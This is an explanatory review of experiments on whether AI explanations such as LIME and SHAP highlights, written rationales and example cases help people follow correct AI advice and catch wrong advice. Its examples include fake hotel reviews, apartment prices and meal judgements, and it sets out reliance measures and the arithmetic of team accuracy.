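# Do explanations help people adopt correct AI recommendations? The evidence on feature attributions and written rationales

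## What is an explained AI recommendation, and how is its effect on people measured?

Many AI systems make recommendations to people, who then make the final decision. For example, a model may suggest a diagnosis that a doctor can accept or overrule, or suggest refusing a loan that a bank officer can still approve. Such a recommendation is called AI advice. The system can also show an explanation of why it recommends what it does. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing these explanations.

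Much of this work is motivated by the hope that people who see the grounds for a recommendation will follow good advice and catch bad advice. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor knows enough about flu to judge whether those reasons make sense. Researchers have since tested this hope in many experiments, with mixed results.

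Fake hotel reviews are a convenient running example because researchers have used them repeatedly and the task of spotting them is easy to picture. Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews in 2024. According to Tripadvisor (2025), automated checks passed 87.8% of them, rejected 7.3% and flagged the other 4.9%, roughly 1.5 million, for human moderators. A moderator looking at a flagged review has to decide whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel.

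People are bad at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott and colleagues (2011) collected genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and had online workers write fake ones, so the right answer was known for every review. Their three human judges did little better than guessing, and all three tended to judge reviews genuine. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) puts human accuracy on this collection at 57% for positive reviews and 61% for negative ones. Automated classifiers do better, so a moderator has good reason to want advice.

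### Highlighted words and written reasons

A feature attribution explains a model's output by scoring or highlighting the parts of the input that moved it. For example, if a classifier gives the review "My husband loved Chicago" a 0.70 probability of being fake, the attribution might score each word by its effect on that probability. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the classifier as a box that anyone can query but nobody can open. For text it works like this:

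1. Make many copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability.
3. Give more weight to copies that stay close to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the results, with one coefficient per word. The coefficients are the scores.

Suppose the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50 without "husband", to 0.40 without "Chicago" and to 0.30 without either. Removing "my" or "loved" makes no difference. There are sixteen possible copies, including the full sentence and the empty one. If the linear model weights each copy by the share of words it keeps, it gives "Chicago" about 0.26, "husband" about 0.16 and the other two words almost nothing. The moderator would see "Chicago" in a strong colour and "husband" in a fainter one.

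In a real example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, a spam filter gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the variations that Molnar prints, the probability drops to 0.17 whenever "channel!" is missing, and LIME assigns all the weight to that word. Molnar warns that repeating LIME's random sampling can produce a different explanation.

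SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the input. They then add the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. The change depends on the order in which features are added, so they average it over all possible orders.

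Take 0.30 as the base value for the review. If "Chicago" arrives before "husband", it lifts the probability from 0.30 to 0.50. If it arrives after, it lifts the probability from 0.40 to 0.70. The average of those two gains is 0.25, and the same sum for "husband" gives 0.15. Base value and scores add up exactly to the model's output: 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70. LIME offers no such guarantee, and its linear model in this example gives the full sentence 0.69. (Real SHAP software usually fills in a missing feature with values from other data, and it samples the combinations, because their number doubles with every feature.)

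Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* stresses that a word's SHAP score is its average contribution, not the effect of removing the word. For example, deleting "Chicago" from the full sentence lowers the probability by 0.30, but its SHAP score is 0.25.

Both methods produce scores that describe the classifier, so the moderator still has to judge whether a mention of Chicago is good evidence of a fake review. Sometimes that works well. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and used LIME to show that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Anyone can see that those words have nothing to do with religion, but it is much harder to tell whether "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review.

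A rationale is an explanation, written by a person or a model, that gives reasons for the recommended answer. A rationale for this review might be: "The writer names the city and a companion but mentions no room, no staff and no price, as if from someone who never stayed there." The moderator can check that claim against the review. But a fluent reason may not be the one that produced the classifier's output, whereas LIME and SHAP at least start from what the classifier does when its input changes.

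The experiments also use two other kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases with known answers, such as three proven fakes that resemble the flagged review. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. For example, the system would have labelled this review genuine if it had not contained the word "Chicago".

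### The comparison that isolates the explanation

To test whether AI recommendations and explanations help people, researchers measure accuracy on the same kind of cases under up to four conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, people who see the AI's recommendation, and people who see the recommendation with an explanation. Some studies have left out the third condition, which is called the prediction-only baseline.

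To measure what an explanation adds, a study needs a prediction-only baseline, in which people see the AI's answer without the explanation. Suppose moderators get 55% of reviews right alone, 75% when they see the classifier's answer and 76% when they see the answer with highlights. A study that compared only the first and last figures would report a gain of 21 points from explained AI, although 20 of those points came from the answer and only one from the highlights. Some studies use a stricter baseline that also shows the AI's confidence in its answer, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) did.

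Comparing the team with the AI-alone condition shows whether the person adds anything. Complementary performance, or synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a property that a given team either has or lacks on a given set of cases. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone lacks it, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would let the AI decide.

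### Two rates behind one accuracy figure

Team accuracy depends on how people treat correct advice and how they treat wrong advice. A simple identity connects them:

T = a·c + (1 − a)·r

Here T is the team's accuracy and a is the AI's accuracy. The acceptance rate on correct advice, c, is the share of correct recommendations that people follow. The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong recommendations after which the person still answers correctly. The first term counts correct advice that people accepted, and the second counts errors they corrected.

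The table applies the identity to a hypothetical explanation that makes people slightly more likely to accept whatever the AI recommends. The explanation raises c from 85% to 90% and lowers r from 35% to 25%.

| AI accuracy (a) | Condition | c | r | Team accuracy (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Prediction only | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| 90% | With explanation | 90% | 25% | 83.5% |
| 60% | Prediction only | 85% | 35% | 65% |
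| 60% | With explanation | 90% | 25% | 64% |

People behave identically in the two halves of the table. The explanation appears to help with the strong AI, although people catch fewer errors and the team is still less accurate than the AI alone (90%), but the same explanation makes the team less accurate with the weak AI. The break-even point in this example is an AI accuracy of two thirds. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI will therefore look useful whenever the AI is accurate enough, which bears on the claim that gains appear mainly where the AI alone beats both the person and the team.

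Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, do the same arithmetic in different notation and include a more extreme hypothetical case. An AI is right 70% of the time. People who cannot tell its good advice from its bad follow half of it and reach 50% accuracy. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, so they reject every wrong recommendation. Another makes them follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

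Overreliance means following wrong advice, underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. A score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines results for correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

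Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition because it judges people with hindsight. If an AI is right nine times in ten and nobody can spot its errors, the sensible policy is to accept all its advice, yet the definition would count one case in ten as overreliance. The definition can also give conflicting results. When a team does worse than its AI, that suggests people follow the advice too rarely, but a count of individual cases may show that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice.

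Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, they separate the accuracy lost by siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall from the accuracy lost by siding with it in the wrong cases. This approach seems better, but it has greater data requirements, and most experiments report the simpler rates.

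### Why some experiments ask for an answer first

The acceptance rate has a weakness of its own. A moderator who already thinks a review is fake, and then reads that the AI thinks so too, counts as having followed the advice even though it changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for the person's answer before showing the advice. They set aside all cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and define two measures on the rest:

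- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. It is the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person stays with the correct answer.

The researchers tried the measures on the fake-review task with 200 people recruited online, and dropped one from the analysis. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. Half the participants saw only the classifier's answer, and the other half also saw LIME highlights. The classifier was 86% accurate on the full data, but the researchers picked the reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong.

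With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, which is right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). So people accepted more helpful corrections without clearly giving up more of their own correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of explanations, and these two measures support that interpretation.

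The evidence that highlights improved accuracy is weaker. Final accuracy was 53.94% without highlights and 56.30% with them, a difference that was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues put more weight on the change from first to final answer. Accuracy fell 1.56 points without highlights and rose 2.45 points with them, and these changes differed significantly. But the group with highlights was already 1.65 points less accurate before seeing them, which accounts for about 40% of the difference between the changes. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

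Schemmer and colleagues call the low relative AI reliance in the group without highlights a sign of severe underreliance. However, the advice was correct on only half of the 16 reviews, and participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so someone who ignored the classifier would have done slightly better than someone who always followed it. Balancing the sample provides enough cases of both correct and incorrect advice, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much people should rely on a classifier that is usually right.

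Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may cling to that answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this reduced switching in their own experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before the advice arrives. Still, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed on appropriate reliance asked for a first answer, and 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach.

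The main advantage of measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately is that it can show when an explanation raises one and lowers the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this for explanations that included examples. They produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, meaning people more often switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. They also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, meaning people less often kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

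Trust is separate from all of these measures. It is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually record with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with a recommendation. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. In the fake-review experiment, the highlights changed behaviour but average trust barely changed, at 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people with more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence about whether an explanation changed people's decisions, and no evidence about whether people understood the model,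 which requires a separate test.

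## Do explanations help people understand how the AI decides?

People may feel that they understand an AI system, be able to predict its output for a new case, or be able to tell when that output is wrong. Experiments show that people often have one of these kinds of understanding without another. For example, a moderator who has seen hundreds of highlighted hotel reviews may feel that they understand the classifier and correctly expect it to label most reviews that mention Chicago as fake, but still be unable to tell which of those reviews came from real guests.

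Questionnaires measure whether people feel they understand a model. To test whether people can predict its outputs, researchers use forward simulation. Participants first study some cases together with the model's outputs, then guess its outputs for new cases. Researchers score each guess against the model's output, even when that output is wrong, so if a classifier labels a genuine review fake, the correct guess is "fake".

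The meaning of a test score depends heavily on whether participants can see the explanation during the test. With SHAP, for example, participants who can see the base value and the feature scores can add them up to get the model's output, so a high test score may show only that they can read a chart. If the researchers remove the explanation, the test measures what participants have learned about the model.

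### Apartment prices and the third bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its full formula (a "clear" model) or just its prediction (a "black box"). The clear two-feature model fits on one line:

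price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

That is a better explanation than LIME or SHAP can usually offer, because it is the whole model and leaves nothing out.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately (p < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

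The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which was shown to participants as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The model ignores how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment can use, and anyone looking at the formula could have worked that out. Yet people who saw a clear model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003).

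The second experiment repeated this with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels and got the same result. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and the difference between clear and black-box models disappeared. The difference came back in the fourth experiment, but it was not measurable among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more.

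Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in a clear model distract people from the apartment itself. They also suspect that people who could simulate the model well anchored on the inflated price, since they had just entered it themselves and may have stuck to it. Anchoring on their own guess can't fully explain the difference, because it still appeared in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step. The effect of the warning fits the distraction explanation better.

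These results on errors come from a few unusual apartments on which the model made the same kind of mistake. They are weak evidence that transparency generally makes people worse at catching errors, but much stronger evidence that people can know exactly how a model works and still miss a large error. More detail did not help. In the first two experiments, people who saw the transparent eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output and at estimating prices, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

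### Studying an explanation and deciding with one

Forward simulation forces people to pay attention to the explanation, but someone making a real decision can ignore it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this difference changes which explanation looks best. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgements with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

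In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

People recovered from 63% of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but from only 48% when they saw ingredient lists (p = 0.01). When the AI's advice was correct, the two explanations did about equally well, at 78% and 81%. In one error, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who saw four plates of fries next to the churros had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

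Participants reported understanding the AI's recommendations equally well with both explanations, although their recovery rates differed by 15 points. The prediction test didn't reveal the difference either, so neither measure would have shown which explanation helped people catch more errors. The decision-makers preferred the AI whose explanation helped people catch fewer errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested the AI's recommendations without explanations. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The six-point gain from adding an explanation is evidence in favour of explanations, but I would not give it much weight.

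The group without explanations had only 19 people, and the significance test (p = 0.02) treated about 2,000 answers as independent even though each person gave 24. But Buçinca and colleagues report that a nearly identical repeat of the study gave the same main results.

What people already know about the subject also matters. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether an area's main tree cover was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each participant judged 32 cases, answering once before and once after seeing the model's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance, feature contributions (a form of feature attribution), similar past cases or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin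 then tested participants' understanding of the model and separately asked how well they felt they understood it.

The explanations' effects differed greatly between the two tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer follow-up with three experiments, judged explanations by whether they improved understanding, helped people recognise the model's uncertainty and helped them trust it to the right degree. On the unfamiliar task, many explanations did none of these things. On the familiar task, feature contributions did more of them than other types of explanation, even when the model was complex. This is plausible because a person who learns that a defendant's age raised the predicted risk can ask whether it should have, while few people have a view on how elevation should affect a prediction of spruce.

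### What people learn from feature attributions

Two experiments from 2026 show more clearly what people take from feature attributions. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 335 people predicted the outputs of models that classified wine quality, forest cover or personal income from five attributes. Some participants never saw an explanation. Others trained with signed bars, which showed how strongly each attribute pushed the model towards one label or the other, and then took the test both with and without them. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's output correctly.

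| Model's task | No explanation at any point | Signed bars visible | Signed bars removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 86% | 80% |
| Forest cover | 58% | 95% | 57% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 84% | 67% |

The gains were very large while the bars were visible. On forest cover, the whole gain disappeared when the bars were removed, which suggests that people had learned to read the chart but nothing lasting about the model. On income, people kept most of the gain, perhaps because age, education and marriage are easier to connect with income than hillshade is with trees.

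In a smaller study, the same researchers asked 20 students to think aloud. Everyone who saw signed bars ended up roughly adding them, often by looking only at the longest ones. Students who saw bars that showed importance without direction used a mixture of strategies, and some looked for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the attributes' values. In the main experiment, accuracy with these unsigned bars was 80% on income but only 62% on forest cover and 65% on wine. So on two of the three tasks, most of the benefit came from showing the direction, which also reveals the answer.

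CoAX is a computer model that combines these strategies with limits on memory and attention. It matched individual participants' answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did. All these figures may make the explanations look somewhat more helpful than they are, because the researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an explanation that did not reveal the AI's answer. The 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant class A and a dip meant class B, but random peaks and dips of similar size made that stretch hard to find. A heatmap highlighted the stretch without showing which class it indicated. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more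 with the heatmap still visible.

The researchers varied how correct the heatmap was by sliding it partly off the stretch that mattered. Participants correctly predicted 69.0% of the AI's decisions with full overlap, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% overlap, and 52.5% with 55% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from full to 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the drop to 70% was clear, and reducing overlap to 55% made no meaningful further difference. A moderately inaccurate attribution may therefore be about as uninformative as a very inaccurate one. This is a concern for LIME and SHAP because users normally can't check how accurately an attribution describes the model.

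Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw one, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. A rule about curves is hard to put into words, so some of these 11 may have understood more than they could say.

As the heatmaps became less correct, participants' feeling of understanding declined much less than their ability to predict the AI's decisions. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, so more than a third of people in those groups felt they understood an AI whose decisions they could barely predict. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and only modestly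 (r = 0.28 to 0.43). Baer and colleagues had no group without a heatmap, so their results can't show whether misplaced highlights mislead people or just fail to help them.

### Does understanding the model lead to better decisions?

Neither of the 2026 experiments asked people to make a decision with the AI's advice, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an AI's output is different from deciding well. The apartment experiments test the link most directly, because the same people predicted the model's output and made decisions with its advice. Those who predicted it best didn't follow it more closely when it was right or correct it better when it was badly wrong. In the meal experiments, two explanations made the AI equally predictable, but people caught more errors with one than with the other. Better understanding, as measured by forward simulation, therefore doesn't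 reliably lead to better decisions.

Being able to predict the model's output adds little because a person who receives advice can already see that output. It would help to know where the output is likely to be wrong. The wine model was 79% accurate, and someone who could predict its every output would still need to know something about wine to find the other 21%. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) tested how well people could tell when the AI was right or wrong, with a prediction-only baseline. People could do this to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change how well they did it.

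People who know how a model works can still find its errors if they look for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their test apartments by noticing that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and looking for homes it would overprice. Participants who saw a clear model had the same figure on the screen, but they were estimating one price after another. Even with the warning, they corrected the model no better than people who could not see the formula.

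## Why did early gains appear mainly when the AI was better than the person and the team?

Several early experiments reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI gave them recommendations with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these experiments and found that in every one, the AI alone did better than people working alone or with its help.

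The table gives their figures for seven of the eight. The last column shows the team's improvement over the person divided by the AI's lead over the person.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews, follow-up | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
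| Income above $50,000 | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| Loan defaults | Score scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The eighth study used a trivia game and described the AI as better than top players, but gave no accuracy figure for it on the questions people saw. When a paper reported several experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which the person and the AI were closest in accuracy, which gave the team its best chance of beating both. They also mention a possible exception, a 2005 book recommender. The person and the system together probably beat either alone, but the study never compared explanations with something simpler, such as showing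 the book's title.

The table compares teams with people working alone, so it can't show what the explanations added beyond the AI's answers. The 74.6% in the first row comes from a group that saw no explanation.

### Fake reviews with real and random highlights

That first row comes from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 80 people online for each condition. Each person did three practice reviews, then judged 20 reviews of Chicago hotels and earned a bonus for every right answer. The AI was a simple linear classifier that got 87% of the 320 test reviews right.

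Some participants saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier. It used a single colour, so it didn't show whether a word counted towards "fake" or "genuine". Others saw two similar reviews with known labels, one fake and one genuine.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
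| The AI's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap were 21.4 points more accurate than people working alone. About half of that gain came from the AI's answer. The right comparison for judging the explanation is with people who saw only the answer, and the heatmap group was 10.6 points more accurate than they were, a substantial benefit. People who saw a heatmap without the AI's answer did only slightly better than people with no help.

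Lai and Tan also showed one group the AI's answer with words highlighted at random. These highlights contained no information about the review or the classifier, yet people followed the AI's answer significantly more often than when they saw the answer alone. The acceptance rate was 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones (p < 0.001). In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalyzed the study and estimated that real heatmaps raised accuracy 10 points above the prediction-only baseline, while random ones raised it 7 points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on which words were highlighted.

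Lai and Tan take the difference between 73.4% and 78.7% as evidence that people got something useful from the real heatmap. That may be right, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. In all five conditions they analysed, people followed correct advice more often than wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice was significant with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and with random highlights (p = 0.015), but not with the real heatmap.

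The heatmap group's published averages, 72.5% accuracy and a 78.7% acceptance rate, imply that people followed about 79% of the AI's correct advice and 74% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 reviews, they would have caught about 34 of the AI's 130 errors and rejected about 180 of its 870 correct answers.

Another part of the experiment makes persuasion look even more important. Lai and Tan told some participants, falsely, that the classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people told "50%" followed it more often and were more accurate than people told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when participants were also told that 50% means "correct 5 out of 10 times". A plain percentage seems to have made the AI sound credible whatever the number was, and because the AI was right 87% of the time, following it more often made people more accurate.

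### Why more agreement is enough

Persuasion can produce this pattern without any improvement in judgement. Recall that team accuracy is T = a·c + (1 − a)·r, where a is the AI's accuracy, c the acceptance rate on correct advice and r the recovery rate. In a two-choice task, anyone who rejects wrong advice automatically gives the right answer. So if an explanation makes people accept d more of all advice, correct or wrong, c rises by d and r falls by d:

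change in T = a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)d

Ten points more acceptance is worth 7.4 points of accuracy when the AI is right 87% of the time, 5 points at 75% and nothing at 50%. At 40%, it costs 2 points. (With more than two options, someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose a wrong answer. The extra acceptance then does less harm, and persuasion can pay off with an AI that is right less than half the time.)

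People who accept every recommendation are exactly as accurate as the AI, which also limits how much they can gain. To beat the AI, they have to catch more errors than the number of correct answers they reject. This is hard when the AI makes few errors. If it is 87% accurate, someone who rejects only a tenth of its correct answers loses 87 right answers in 1,000 cases and has to catch 87 of the 130 errors to break even.

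*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same limit as a range. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. If they follow 90%, the range is 56.7% to 76.7%. (The paper prints 43.3% and 77.7%, which doesn't fit its own definitions.) If they follow all of it, their accuracy equals the AI's.

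These formulas fit the fake-review results surprisingly well. The heatmap group followed 78.7% of the classifier's advice and reached 72.5% accuracy. A person who followed the same share without being able to tell right advice from wrong would reach 71.2%. The prediction-only group reached 61.9%, which such a person would get by following about 66% of the advice. If that group also couldn't tell right advice from wrong, the rise in acceptance accounts for about 9 of the 10.6 points that the heatmap added.

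*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a more recent experiment, measured both rates and found the same pattern. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants saw its advice in one of four formats. Between the first format and the fourth, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while overrides of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Correct decisions still rose from 61.7% to 66.9% of all cases. Raees and Papangelis argue that such a gain isn't appropriate reliance, since people are merely complying with an accurate system.

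### Teaching people what the highlights mean

People may have got little from the highlighted words because they didn't know what to make of them. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether a short tutorial would help. "Chicago" is a reasonable clue that a hotel review is fake, because someone who imagines a stay tends to name the city, while a real guest is more likely to mention specific places. But that is hard to guess from a coloured word, and all 12 people who studied highlighted examples in a pilot were confused about why the words mattered. One just memorised them: "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

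The main study had three experiments with 480 people each. In the first, people who had taken a tutorial and then worked without help reached about 60% accuracy. In the second, everyone took a tutorial first, and most groups also got help while judging the reviews. Single-colour highlights made no measurable difference (p = 0.67). Highlighting words associated with genuine reviews in green and words associated with fake ones in red raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the AI's answer, a statement of the AI's accuracy and written guidelines brought no significant further gain.

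The two highlight colours largely reveal the AI's answer. The classifier is linear, so its answer depends on the sum of the word weights, and it usually labels a review with mostly dark red words as fake. The gain of about ten points is relative to people who had only the tutorial, and no group saw the AI's answer without highlights. We therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer it revealed, and the gain doesn't show that people had learned to judge reviews without the AI's answer.

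Lai and colleagues see some hope for synergy because 26 of the 320 people who saw two-colour highlights (8.1%) beat the classifier on their own 20 reviews. Only 2 of 480 did in the first experiment. The improvement is real, but with only 20 reviews each, a few people will beat the classifier by luck, and more will if the group averages 70% than if it averages 60%.

In the third experiment, participants did better with highlights from the linear classifier, which was 86.3% accurate, than with highlights from a neural network that was 90.9% accurate. They didn't see either model's answer. The result suggests that when people have to work from an explanation, the team's performance can depend on the explanation's content as well as the AI's accuracy.

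### Income predictions with a smaller gap

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) criticised the first fake-review study in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They argued that because the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate, anything that advertised the AI's superiority would make people accept more of its advice and so raise accuracy by default. They set up a task in which the AI and people were closer in accuracy.

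Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw how often people with each attribute earned that much, and practised on 20 cases with feedback. They then judged 40 more, answering on their own before choosing between their answer and the AI's. The researchers chose many cases where the AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. People working alone got 65% right.

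The first experiment had 72 participants and tested whether showing people the AI's confidence in each answer helps them. People who saw it relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, whereas people who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every level. But accuracy didn't measurably improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. If the AI is more accurate than people even when it is unsure, they gain nothing by relying on their own judgement in those cases.

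The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of each fact's SHAP score. People who saw the chart switched to the AI's answer about as often as those who saw the answer alone (p = 0.66), and much less often than those who saw its confidence. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and if anything it was lower with the chart. So in this study the team did better than people working alone, but explanations brought no gain over showing only the AI's answer.

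I consider this weak evidence that the chart had no effect. Only nine people saw it, and the researchers recruited them separately and compared them with similarly small groups from the first experiment. They could easily have missed an effect of several points. But the result changes how to read the 73% in the table of early studies, which Bansal and colleagues describe as the accuracy of the best team. Since accuracy tended to be lower with explanations, that team probably didn't have any.

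Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chart didn't alert people to doubtful predictions because they had to add up the bars to see that the AI was unsure. When it is unsure, the bars pointing up and down nearly cancel out. Instead of adding them up, people may check whether the longest bar makes sense. In two of the doubtful cases, the longest bar was marital status, which is a sensible reason to expect a higher income and is also common in confident predictions.

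### How far the pattern can be trusted

Bansal and colleagues' observation is accurate for the experiments they listed, but eight hand-picked studies are a small basis for a general rule. Readers could also easily mistake it for a claim about what explanations add. Of the five studies in the table that this report has described, only the first fake-review study found a clear gain over the prediction-only baseline. The gain in the meal study was smaller and far less certain. The income study found no gain, and people in the apartment study followed a model no more closely when they could see its formula. The fake-review follow-up had no prediction-only baseline.

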